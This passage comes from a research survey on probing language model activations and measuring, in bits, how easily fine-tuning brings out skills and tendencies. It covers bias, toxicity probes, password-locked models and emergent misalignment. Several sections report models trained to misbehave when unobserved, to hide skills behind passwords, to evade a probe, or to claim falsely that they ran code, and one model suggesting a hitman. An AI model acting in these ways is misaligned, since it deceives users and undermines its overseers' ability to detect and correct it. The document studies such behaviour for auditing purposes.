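Compression fell to 1.4, not far above uniform guessing. Performance dropped by 5 points on questions that required gender but stayed the same on neutral questions, so the models had been using gender information to find the right documents. But performance fell equally for questions about women and men, so the gap between them did not change.

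The researchers conclude that this bias comes from the documents or the questions. Articles about women might be less informative, or the questions about them harder. The projection removes only the gender information a linear classifier can detect, so a nonlinear trace might still contribute. Even so, the result is a warning against assuming the cause of a bias. Gender did not produce this one, though a researcher would naturally have blamed it because it was easy to extract and the models used it.

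Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, probed OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper for the speaker's gender in 19 languages. The more accurately a probe could identify gender in a language, the lower Whisper's error rate was for women relative to men (correlation −0.65). The study used the probe's F-score instead of code length, and a correlation over 19 languages may have many causes. But the result contradicts any general rule that easily readable gender information means worse treatment of women.

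### Bias inside newer language models

Chatbots pose a similar problem because safety training teaches them to avoid biased answers. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compared stereotyping across several tasks, using a score on which about 0.5 is neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on question answering, so its answers strongly favored the opposite of the stereotype. Safety-trained models still showed stereotyped associations on tasks that looked less like bias tests. Two versions of Grok-4.1 averaged above 0.82 across all tasks. These tests measure output, so they show that bias can depend on the format of the question but do not locate it in the activations.

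In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined the activations of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. To find a direction that represents expertise, they averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. They then added remarks about the user to professional questions and measured how far the activations moved in that direction and how difficult the answers were to read.

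Expertise scores varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of the answers did. In the smallest model, for example, users described as White or Black scored higher than those described as Hispanic or Asian. The averaged results are ambiguous, however, and the researchers report no significant differences by gender or race. Differences by income appeared in both the answers and the activations.

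One experiment tested whether the direction affects decisions by pushing activations along it while models judged 111 résumés for an IT job. Pushing toward "beginner" lowered Llama 3's hiring rate from 95% to 41% and the smallest Gemma's from 50% to 25%. The direction can therefore influence decisions, but the experiment does not show that mentioning a person's race or gender moves the activations far enough to do so.

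Changes inside a model sometimes carry over to its decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In most settings, classifiers built on these models then made fairer predictions about matters such as credit and employment. The researchers did not measure code length, so it is unknown whether it would have predicted the improvement.

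### Predicting bias after retraining

In the occupation experiment, compression was a poor guide to the models' predictions before retraining. It accounted for 5% of the variation in the total true-positive gap before retraining and 45% afterward. For the correlation between gaps and the share of women, the figure rose from 5% to 30%. The increases were smaller in DeBERTa, another transformer, from 0% to 20% for the total gap and from 2% to 12% for the correlation.

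Not every measure of bias followed this pattern. Compression explained 35% of the variation in the false-positive gap before retraining and 5% after. Oversampled models had the highest compression but the second-smallest false-positive gap. The correlation measure's relationship with compression disappeared when Orgad and colleagues took the share of women in each occupation from US labor statistics instead of the training data.

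The paper's figures support the claim that compression predicts the level of bias after retraining, which is slightly different from the paper's own claim that it predicts how much bias retraining restores. After retraining, the four kinds of model ranked in the same order by average gap as by compression. But retraining raised the correlation by 0.39 for subsampled models and by 0.08 for oversampled ones, although the oversampled models had more than twice the compression. To predict a large increase, an auditor therefore needs to find both that the model's current predictions show little bias and that gender is still easy to extract.

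It is also unclear whether retraining revealed an old tendency or taught a new one. The pretrained RoBERTa had never learned to predict occupations, yet a new layer trained on its activations and biased data produced a correlation of 0.84. Bias after retraining therefore shows that the activations make the bias easy to learn, but not that the model had kept its earlier bias.

A short code for gender was therefore good reason to expect that the model's predictions would become more biased if someone trained a new last layer on biased data. This matters because developers often reuse a fine-tuned model for another task. A developer who puts a new classifier on the subsampled model should expect much of the bias to return, even though the model's own predictions look far fairer than the ordinary model's.

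## Toxicity inside and outside more than twenty language models

*Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) studied toxicity, defined as language likely to make people leave a discussion, in more than twenty models, mostly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families. Models whose activations showed the toxicity of a prompt more clearly tended to write less toxic continuations. This differs from the occupation experiment, where easily readable gender information was a warning sign.

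### Four combinations of activations and labels

The experiment used about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings paired with their original continuations. Each model wrote its own continuations. Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scored prompts and continuations from 0 to 1 for general toxicity and five narrower attributes, such as threats and profanity.

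The researchers also stored the activations from every layer, both for the prompt and for the continuation. They trained linear probes to predict the toxicity of either text from the activations for either text, which gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | Activations from | Toxicity label from | Highest probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Prompt | 0.73 |
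| Output | Continuation | Continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Continuation | 0.67 |

These are averages over six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Waldis and colleagues call the probe score "information strength". It seems to be a correlation between predicted and actual toxicity rather than an accuracy, since the labels are continuous, and it is not a code length. They used compression and selectivity only to check the results, and both supported the same account of the layers.

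Information about toxicity peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. The peak came later for attributes that depend on context. Identity attacks, for example, were easiest to read around layer 7, while sexually explicit language, which often depends on a single word, peaked earlier. Probes became less consistent in the later layers. Layers 1 and 23 had similar average scores, but the standard deviation across probes was 0.006 for layer 1 and 0.038 for layer 23.

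### Input labels and behavior labels

Suppose the prompt is "Only an idiot would vote for the new bridge." One model continues, "The bridge would cost $40 million, and the old one is still safe." Another continues, "And the idiots who designed it should be fired." The input label is "toxic" for both models, because it describes the prompt. The behavior label describes the continuation, so it is "not toxic" for the first model and "toxic" for the second.

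An input label describes the prompt, so it stays the same whichever model reads it. A probe that predicts the label well shows that the model can recognize toxicity, an ability it needs both to avoid insults and to write them. The gender labels in the biographies were also input labels. A behavior label has to come from the output of the model under study, and it may change if the model samples a different continuation.

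The Backward scenario comes closest to measuring a tendency, because its probe uses only activations on the prompt to predict what the model will write. However, models tend to match the toxicity of their prompts, which is a confound because a probe could predict the continuation fairly well just by detecting a toxic prompt. Among toxic prompts, the correlation between prompt and continuation toxicity was 0.27 for the models and about zero for the original texts.

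With code length, a researcher could correct for this by giving the probe the prompt's toxicity score and measuring how many bits the activations save beyond that:

gain = L(behavior labels | prompt score) − L(behavior labels | prompt score, activations).

If the gain is near zero, the probe on the activations predicts the continuation no better than the prompt's toxicity alone does. Waldis and colleagues did not calculate this gain, so the 0.67 may partly measure how well the probe recognizes the prompt's toxicity.

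### Comparing attributes and comparing models

The researchers measured behavior by taking the highest toxicity score among a model's continuations of each prompt and averaging these scores over prompts. On toxic prompts, the six pretrained models averaged 0.61, compared with 0.34 for the original continuations. The instruction-tuned versions, which were trained to follow requests, averaged 0.33. Probes extracted more information about the prompt's toxicity from the tuned models than from the pretrained ones, but less about the toxicity of the model's own output.

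Across models, the correlation between output toxicity and probe score on toxic prompts reached −0.89 in the Forward scenario and 0.71 in the Backward scenario. Less toxic models carried more information about how toxic the prompt was and less about how toxic their own continuation would be.

When Waldis and colleagues compared the six kinds of toxicity instead of the models, the kinds that the activations encoded more strongly were also more common in the output, with correlations of up to 0.81. This is probably because profanity and explicit language depend on single words, which are easy for a probe to detect and for a model to repeat. An auditor could therefore use the score to guess which kind of toxicity a model produces most, but ranking models by it would put them in roughly the reverse order of their toxicity.

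The correlation of −0.89 across models is less impressive than it looks. On toxic prompts, the six pretrained models scored between 0.58 and 0.63 and their six tuned versions between 0.21 and 0.42. Much of the correlation probably comes from the difference between these two groups, and instruction tuning changes many things besides the encoding of toxicity. Results among the pretrained models are mixed. OLMo encoded toxicity strongly and was the least toxic, but Llama 2 was as toxic as Llama 3 despite encoding toxicity less strongly.

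The positive correlation in the Backward scenario is also hard to interpret, because tuned models rarely write anything toxic. Their behavior labels therefore vary less, which tends to lower any correlation with those labels.

Detoxified models are an exception to the main finding, because a model can become less toxic without encoding toxicity more strongly. Waldis and colleagues examined models that other researchers had detoxified with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favor one of two responses to the same prompt. Llama 3's toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.63 to 0.29, but its activations lost substantial information about toxicity, especially in the upper layers. A probe for the number of words in the prompt also got worse, so the loss was not specific to toxicity.

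### Skipping layers in OLMo

To test whether information about toxicity affects the output, the researchers skipped layers 2 to 10 of the pretrained OLMo, one at a time. Skipping a layer raised output toxicity by an average of 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, and skipping layer 7, which strongly encodes the toxicity of the prompt, raised it by 6.2 points. Profanity rose by as much as 16.0 points, while threats hardly changed.

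They conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. The result is consistent with this, but skipping a layer removes everything the layer computes, and a damaged model might become more toxic for other reasons. They also tested only one model and skipped only layers that encode toxicity strongly, so there is no comparison with layers that encode it weakly. Erasing only the toxicity information, for example with LEACE, would be a better test.

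### Information that can be used either way

A controlled experiment on training data produced the opposite relationship. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with the OLMo-1B design, keeping the amount of clean web text constant and adding different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, up to 25% of the data. Linear probes identified toxic statements about one percentage point more accurately on average in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none. But the models' own output became more toxic as the amount of 4chan data increased.

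The extra information was still useful. Li and colleagues steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, away from toxicity. Up to a point, steered models were less toxic when they had seen more 4chan data. The suggested explanation is that a rare concept has to share its direction in the activations with unrelated concepts. They define the entanglement of a feature with direction vᵢ as

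Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each direction has length 1. If entanglement is high, pushing activations away from toxicity also changes something else. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, a feature's entanglement fell as it became more common in the data.

An earlier study shows that a probe trained on input labels can find a direction that affects output. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe that recognized toxic comments from GPT-2's activations with 94% accuracy. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer reduced the average toxicity of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.245. Fine-tuning with DPO reduced it to 0.208 but barely changed the weights that promote toxic words. Instead, DPO slightly shifted the activations so that they didn't trigger those weights,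 and the researchers could easily reverse the effect.

Two models that refuse harmful requests equally often can also differ inside. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen1.5 models of three sizes on the same safe responses, but first trained one copy of each on 1,000 harmful responses. Both copies ended up refusing nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then translated activations at several points in the response into the 20 most likely words, and counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The copies first trained on harmful responses had slightly more of these words, about 0.1 more per 20-word list in the 4-billion-parameter model. They also initially relapsed faster when the researchers trained both copies on new harmful examples.

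The count excluded words that only recognized a hazard or concerned safety. This usefully refines the input labels, since "phishing" in the activations may be part of a warning or a plan. But a word that names a harmful method does not show that the model intends to use that method, and a model may need the word to explain its refusal.

### Training a model against a probe

A developer with a good toxicity probe might train the model to lower the probe's score, but the model could learn to avoid detection while remaining just as toxic. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a version of this problem in text classifiers. They trained each network so that a second classifier could not recover facts about the writer from the network's activations. The second classifier's accuracy fell to chance, but a new classifier trained afterward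 on the same activations did substantially better.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. They asked it to respond to toxic comments and labeled each response with a separate toxicity classifier, so their probes used behavior labels. In one method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with the loss

L(total) = L(language modeling) + λ · p(toxic),

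where p(toxic) is the frozen probe's estimate from the model's activations and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the other method, they used DPO and let either the probe or a text classifier choose the preferred response.

The table shows how well different probes separated toxic from nontoxic responses after training. The values are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random toxic response gets a higher probe score than a random nontoxic one. Held-out probes were trained before the model changed but were not used to change it.

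| Training method | Share of toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
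| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Fine-tuning against one probe lowered that probe's AUC from 0.974 to 0.942, but new probes reached 0.973, so the toxicity information was still there in a slightly different direction. The penalty barely improved behavior, since the rates of 0.35 and 0.38 differ by only three responses out of 100. DPO with a probe reduced toxicity from a starting rate of 0.23 without much loss of detection. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between responses by their probe scores favors preserving the difference that the probe detects.

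The largest loss occurred after DPO with a text classifier, where no probe took part in the training. The older held-out probes scored 0.866 and the retrained ones only 0.770. Since a linear probe could still detect toxicity with a score of about 0.866, the retrained probes probably failed to find a direction that existed. This row is hard to interpret because the results are noisy and come from one random seed, but it does show that a poor score from a retrained probe doesn't prove the information is gone.

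### Fixed probes and the online code

A score from a fixed probe depends on the model continuing to represent the property in the same way. Training can change that representation even when it doesn't target the probe. If toxicity moves to a new direction, a fixed probe that is still 95% confident but right only half the time needs 2.2 bits per label on average, more than twice the 1 bit needed when guessing. Someone who relied on that number would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents toxicity.

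Code length from a fixed probe can also rise when the information hasn't moved. Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning mostly lowered all the probe's scores while keeping toxic responses ranked above nontoxic ones. Such a shift changes log loss but not AUC. If the probe gives a toxic response a 0.9 probability of being toxic, encoding that label takes 0.15 bits. Lowering every score by 3 on the log-odds scale reduces the probability to 0.31 and raises the code length to 1.7 bits.

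The online code avoids both problems because it trains new probes on the current model's activations. If the representation of toxicity has only changed direction or scale, the new probes can learn it again, and the code length should stay roughly the same. If the information is gone, retraining can't recover it, and the code will be about as long as one that encodes the labels using only their overall frequency.

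Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, used description length to test whether demographic information had been removed. They trained BERT together with a small network, the scrubber, whose output was meant to support the main task without revealing attributes such as gender or race. New probes trained on this output predicted the protected attributes at close to chance, and the codes for those attributes were longer than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is much stronger evidence of removal than the failure of the classifier used in training to predict the attributes, though a different kind of probe might still recover some of the information.

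## Dormant skills brought out by a few bits of training

The probes in the toxicity experiments read a model's activations, but they could not measure how much training it would take to change its behavior. Two models might both score zero on a malware test yet need different amounts of training to write working malware. If a few examples are enough, the model probably had most of the skill already, and anyone who can fine-tune it could bring the skill out. A model that needs a large dataset probably has to learn the skill from that training.

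Donoway and colleagues call the first case eliciting a skill and the second teaching it. They introduced excess description length to tell the two apart. They measure it by fine-tuning the language model itself on the examples.

### Calculating excess description length

Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss in bits on training example i, just before it trains on that example. Let n be the number of examples and L(test) the finished model's average loss on new ones. The excess description length is

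EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L(test).

The sum covers only the first pass through the data. Later passes can lower the test loss but add nothing to the sum, since the receiver already has the labels.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on eight examples, and the losses are 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 8 bits. The finished model has a loss of 0.25 bits per new example, so encoding eight of them would take 2 bits. The excess description length is the difference, 6 bits.

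Surplus description length instead subtracts a fixed target, which Donoway and colleagues take to be the best loss any model of the same kind could reach. If that loss is 0.1 bits, the surplus is 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 bits. Anyone with a training log and a test set can calculate the excess, but calculating the surplus requires the best possible loss, which is usually unknown.

As with the bits for learning a probe, a low excess can mean either that the model learned nothing or that it had little left to learn. It is therefore evidence of a dormant skill only if the model performed poorly before training and well afterward.

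The excess also depends on the training procedure. A lower learning rate tends to keep the loss high for longer, which increases the excess even if the final model is equally good. Two values of the excess are comparable only if the training procedure was the same.

### Random labels and overconfident models

Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess is zero when the labels are random. For example, if the labels are coin flips, a model that always predicts 50% takes 100 bits to encode 100 training labels and would take another 100 bits to encode 100 new ones.

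However, the proof assumes that training never makes the model worse on new data, on average. A model that memorizes can violate this assumption. Suppose it gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 throughout the first pass over 100 labels, which takes 100 bits, and then memorizes the labels over several more passes. On new inputs, it now gives a probability of 0.9 to an arbitrary answer. Half of its predictions are right and take 0.15 bits each, and the other half are wrong and take 3.32 bits each, for an average of 1.74 bits, or 174 bits per 100 labels. The excess is 100 − 174, or −74 bits. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the excess can be negative when training harms generalization.

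The excess can also be positive when there is nothing to learn. If the model becomes overconfident during the first pass, encoding the 100 labels may take 130 bits. If the experimenter then goes back to an earlier version of the model that still predicts 50%, the calculated excess will be 130 − 100 = 30 bits. Donoway and colleagues say that a substantially positive excess must come from learnable structure, but that inference is safe only if the same training procedure gives an excess of roughly zero on shuffled labels. They report that it did in their experiments.

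### One example can settle which rule applies

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information on average, but a single label can carry more. Suppose a model gives equal weight to eight rules, and for a certain input one rule predicts "yes" and seven predict "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so a "yes" label takes 3 bits to encode, and it rules out all but one rule. If that rule is always right, the final loss is zero and the excess is 3 bits.

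The model needs these 3 bits only once, but they can help with every new input. If the eight rules usually give eight different answers, then without the example, 1,000 later labels would have taken 3 bits each, or 3,000 bits in total. Donoway and colleagues suggest that elicitation works similarly. When asked "What is 2 + 2?", a pretrained model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". One example can show the model which kind of reply the user wants without having to teach it arithmetic.

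A standard result about Bayesian learners extends this idea to behavior. If a model initially gives a weight w to some way of behaving, then examples of that behavior take at most

log₂(1/w)

more bits to encode than they would for a model that had behaved that way from the start. The extra cost is at most 4 bits for a weight of 1/16 and at most 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024. A low fine-tuning cost might therefore mean that the model already leaned toward the behavior. Fine-tuning only loosely resembles Bayesian updating, so this is a reason to try the measurement rather than a way to convert bits into probabilities.

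### A behavior that appears on one input in a thousand

If a model learns a rule that applies to a fraction π of inputs and lowers the loss by Δ bits on each of them, its average loss on new inputs falls by πΔ bits. For example, a rule that applies to one input in a thousand and lowers the loss by 5 bits each time reduces the average by 0.005 bits.

Such a small change is hard to detect. Among 10,000 training examples from ordinary use, about ten would show the behavior, adding at most 50 bits to the excess. If the losses on individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 bits, the total for 10,000 answers varies by about 200 bits from one sample to the next. With only 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that none shows the behavior.

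The size of the contribution also doesn't show how much a behavior matters, since one dangerous answer in a thousand may be unacceptable. An auditor who knows what triggers the behavior can collect only inputs of that kind, which raises π to 1. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can write examples of the behavior in response to ordinary prompts and measure how readily the model adopts it there. This second approach measures how easily a rare behavior becomes a general one, which is a slightly different quantity.

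### Learning the format instead of the skill

Suppose all the training answers have the form "The answer is 12". At first, encoding an answer takes 6 bits for the fixed words and 4 bits for the number. The model learns the wording over ten examples, as the bits for the fixed words fall steadily from 6 to 0.6, but it never learns to calculate. Over 100 examples, the fixed words take 33 bits and the numbers take 400. The finished model still needs 4 bits per answer, so the excess is 433 − 400 = 33 bits, all from the wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. Here that gives 400 − 400 = 0, which is correct because the model never learned to calculate.

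Something similar may have happened in *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on step-by-step solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. Training on just 29 solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse, although their loss on held-out solutions fell. They had presumably learned to predict what such solutions look like without learning to produce correct ones.

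This problem is harder for tendencies because a style consists partly of its wording. A model might learn only the wording of flattery, opening with "What a brilliant idea!" and then listing the idea's faults. A code length dominated by the opening words would not distinguish this from actual flattery.

### Skills that consist of many parts

To model teaching, Donoway and colleagues consider a task with K separate concepts, each of which saves Δ bits per answer once the model has seen it. The training examples draw concepts at random. The expected excess per example is then approximately

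EDL / n = (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 4 bits each, this is 0.72 bits per example for 50 examples, 1.19 bits for 179 and 0.40 bits for 1,000. It is low for small training sets because they leave out most of the concepts, so the finished model does little better on new questions. It falls once the examples cover nearly every concept, because further examples are redundant.

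When training elicits a skill the model already has, the excess per example should fall from the beginning. A rise followed by a fall suggests that training is teaching the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the excess at several dataset sizes. But the excess can also fall early when a model is learning both a format and a skill, so the model needs to be familiar with the format before the test begins.

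### How many parameters elicitation needs

Another way to limit how much a model learns is to let training change only a few of its weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway, Joren and others chose these weights at random. They then measured how much of the gap in score between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this limited training closed. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 80%, a score of 60% would close half of the gap.

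Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed rose with the number of trained parameters along an S-shaped curve, and the same kind of curve fitted models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper bounds, because a better choice of parameters might achieve the same result with fewer.

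In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed a method for making such updates extremely small. After they trained 13 parameters, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correctly answered 91% of the grade-school math questions in the GSM8K dataset. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and anyone with the original model and the method could rebuild the trained model from them. That seems too little space to hold instructions for solving math problems, so the model must have had nearly all of the skill beforehand.

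This result also shows why failing to bring out a skill with a little training is weak evidence that the skill is missing. The 7-billion-parameter model that gained little from 29 written solutions belongs to the same family. The two experiments used different tasks and training methods, and one method may bring out a skill that another does not.

### Eliciting and teaching compared in bits

*Bits That Count* (2026) measured excess description length on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It found that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance.

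Donoway and colleagues preview what appear to be the same experiments. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which was trained on simple children's stories. In every family, elicitation and teaching produced curves of different shapes.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. That amount fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the pattern for teaching to the pattern for elicitation. Because the target task stayed the same and only the model's earlier training differed, the drop can't be explained by one task being easier than another.

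The experiments also show that parameter counts and bit counts are not interchangeable. Training a small set of parameters did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the excess went above about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicited skills, or more than 1 bit for taught ones. By these figures, eliciting a skill that takes 100 bits requires between 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, while teaching one that takes 100,000 bits requires at most about 100,000 parameters. A thousandfold difference in bits may therefore appear as only a 10- to 100-fold difference in parameters. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the thresholds.

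### Password-locked models

Nobody knows for certain which skills are dormant in an ordinary model, but researchers can create a known case by hiding a skill on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning without the password.

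A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a skill fully. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the people writing the demonstrations aren't skilled enough to supply good examples.

Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. The model had apparently learned to stop imitating a weaker model, which is a more general change than recovering one skill. This makes it harder to measure a particular tendency by how much fine-tuning it takes to bring it out. If a few examples of flattery make a model flatter people, they may have weakened its safety training in general. In that case, unrelated bad behaviors should become more common too, so the auditor needs to test for at least one.

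How easy a skill is to unlock also depends on how it was hidden. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid skills in models with a method based on circuit breaking, which made the skills harder to recover than ordinary password locks did. Prompting still recovered them on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. Measurements on simple password-locked models may therefore underestimate how much training it takes to bring out skills that someone has hidden more carefully.

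### From skills to tendencies

Suppose training a model on ten examples makes it flatter its users. Almost any chatbot can write flattery, so the training did not reveal a hidden ability. It may have shown that the model already tended to flatter, or only that the model learns any style quickly.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether models learn a behavior more easily if they already show it in some hidden situation. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains small matrices added to its layers, and updated only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A language model then judged how strongly the answers showed the behavior. With e(p) for this score after training, their measure is

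R(p) = e(p) / e(1).

A value of 1 means limited training produced as much of the behavior as training all the parameters did. The amount of fine-tuning here is measured in parameters and training steps rather than in bits.

The first experiment used five versions of Qwen3-8B trained to misbehave when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One endorsed faulty reasoning, for instance, and another left out obvious dangers. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten attacks, such as writing the beginning of the answer for the model, failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls.

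The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behavior, none of which mentioned oversight. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five misbehaving models adopted the behavior more strongly than their controls. With too few trainable parameters, neither the misbehaving models nor the controls learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behavior.

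They also trained each misbehaving model on the other four behaviors. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five models learned their own behavior almost as fully as with all the parameters, but this was not true of the other behaviors. This is good evidence against the idea that these models learn any style quickly. The fifth model, which had been trained to leave long tasks unfinished, had trouble learning even its own behavior.

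Training examples can bring out a hidden behavior even if they only resemble it. Kane and colleagues tested seven models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B. One defended the dignity of inanimate objects that users insulted. They trained it on answers about staffing at a recycling company that insisted on respectful handling of old laptops. All seven models learned the related behavior more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did. Kane and colleagues had selected these models because they showed their hidden behaviors clearly, so the result may not hold for weaker tendencies.

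### Tendencies that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also studied behaviors that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to express distress after several rounds of a difficult conversation. In separate runs, the researchers trained it on distressed answers to puzzles, answers in Greek, and answers that mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for the other two.

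The difference is real but smaller than it looks from these numbers. Before any training, Gemma already scored 15 out of 100 for distress and 0 for the other behaviors. Training raised the distress score to 35 with 5% of the parameters and to 39 with all of them, so the untrained model would already have an R of 15 / 39 = 0.38. Counting only the increase gives (35 − 15) / (39 − 15) = 0.83. Full training also reached 61 after 20 steps before falling back to 39, and 35 is only 57% of that peak.

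The researchers had independent evidence of what Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tends to do. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not. Around a million attempts to make it lash out at a user had failed, as had around 920,000 to make it recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. Lashing out first appeared at 10% and recommending drugs at 15%.

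This agrees with the search, but the difference could have other causes. Qwen's developers presumably trained it not to abuse users or recommend drugs, so these behaviors may have taken more bits to encode because training had discouraged them. Some of the difference could also come from how closely the examples match Qwen's style, since one language model wrote the examples of false claims and another wrote those of the other two behaviors.

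Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or detects one that isn't there. The method also requires an auditor to guess which behavior to look for, and it does not reveal what triggers the behavior.

### Comparing a behavior with its opposite

The comparisons so far use other models and unrelated behaviors. Adding the opposite behavior would help to separate a lean toward flattery from other explanations. An auditor would fine-tune copies of the same model on flattery, on harshness and on a neutral style, such as describing everything in terms of the weather. The prompts, answer lengths and training procedure would be the same for all of them. The table gives invented costs in bits for models that had shown none of the three styles beforehand:

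| Model | Flattery | Harshness | Neutral style | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 160 | 150 | Leans toward flattery |
| B | 40 | 45 | 42 | Learns any style quickly |
| C | 40 | 160 | 42 | Resists harshness |

All three models need the same number of bits to learn flattery. Comparing flattery only with harshness would not distinguish A from C, and comparing it only with the neutral style would not distinguish B from C.

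The neutral style needs to be about as complex as flattery, but it is hard to judge whether it is by reading examples. A reference model with no known lean can help. Suppose the reference model takes 90 bits to encode flattery and 140 to encode the neutral style. Flattery then takes 50 fewer bits than the neutral style for the reference model and 110 fewer for model A, so about 60 bits of the difference are specific to model A. The same subtraction works for harshness. The reference model may have a lean of its own, so it would be better to use several reference models.

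Choosing the opposite behavior also takes care. Kane and colleagues' model that endorses faulty reasoning points out errors by default when there are signs that someone will review its answers, so training it to point out real errors would take almost no bits. A better opposite would be finding fault with sound arguments, which departs from the default about as far as endorsing bad ones does. For the model that leaves out dangers, the opposite would be warning about trivial risks.

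Even a clear result for flattery might reflect a model's past rather than its present behavior. A model may relearn flattery quickly because it once practiced it, even if no prompt would now bring it out. Similarly, the Qwen1.5 models with harmful responses in their past relapsed faster than their copies. To measure this effect, researchers could train a model to flatter in all situations, then train it to stop in all of them. They could then compare how many bits it needs to encode flattery with how many are needed by a model that still flatters in one hidden situation.

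## Why training on bad advice makes a model broadly harmful

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model far more than the training examples require. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It told one user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

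Models trained on insecure code became broadly harmful, but models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Training on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice, has a similar effect, with models giving harmful answers up to 40% of the time.

Training on bad medical advice can make a model broadly harmful, even though the model could fit the data equally well by changing only what it says about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. As in the experiments on spurious cues, two rules fit the data, so they forced a model to learn the narrow rule and compared it with the broad one.

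### Training a model to be harmful only about medicine

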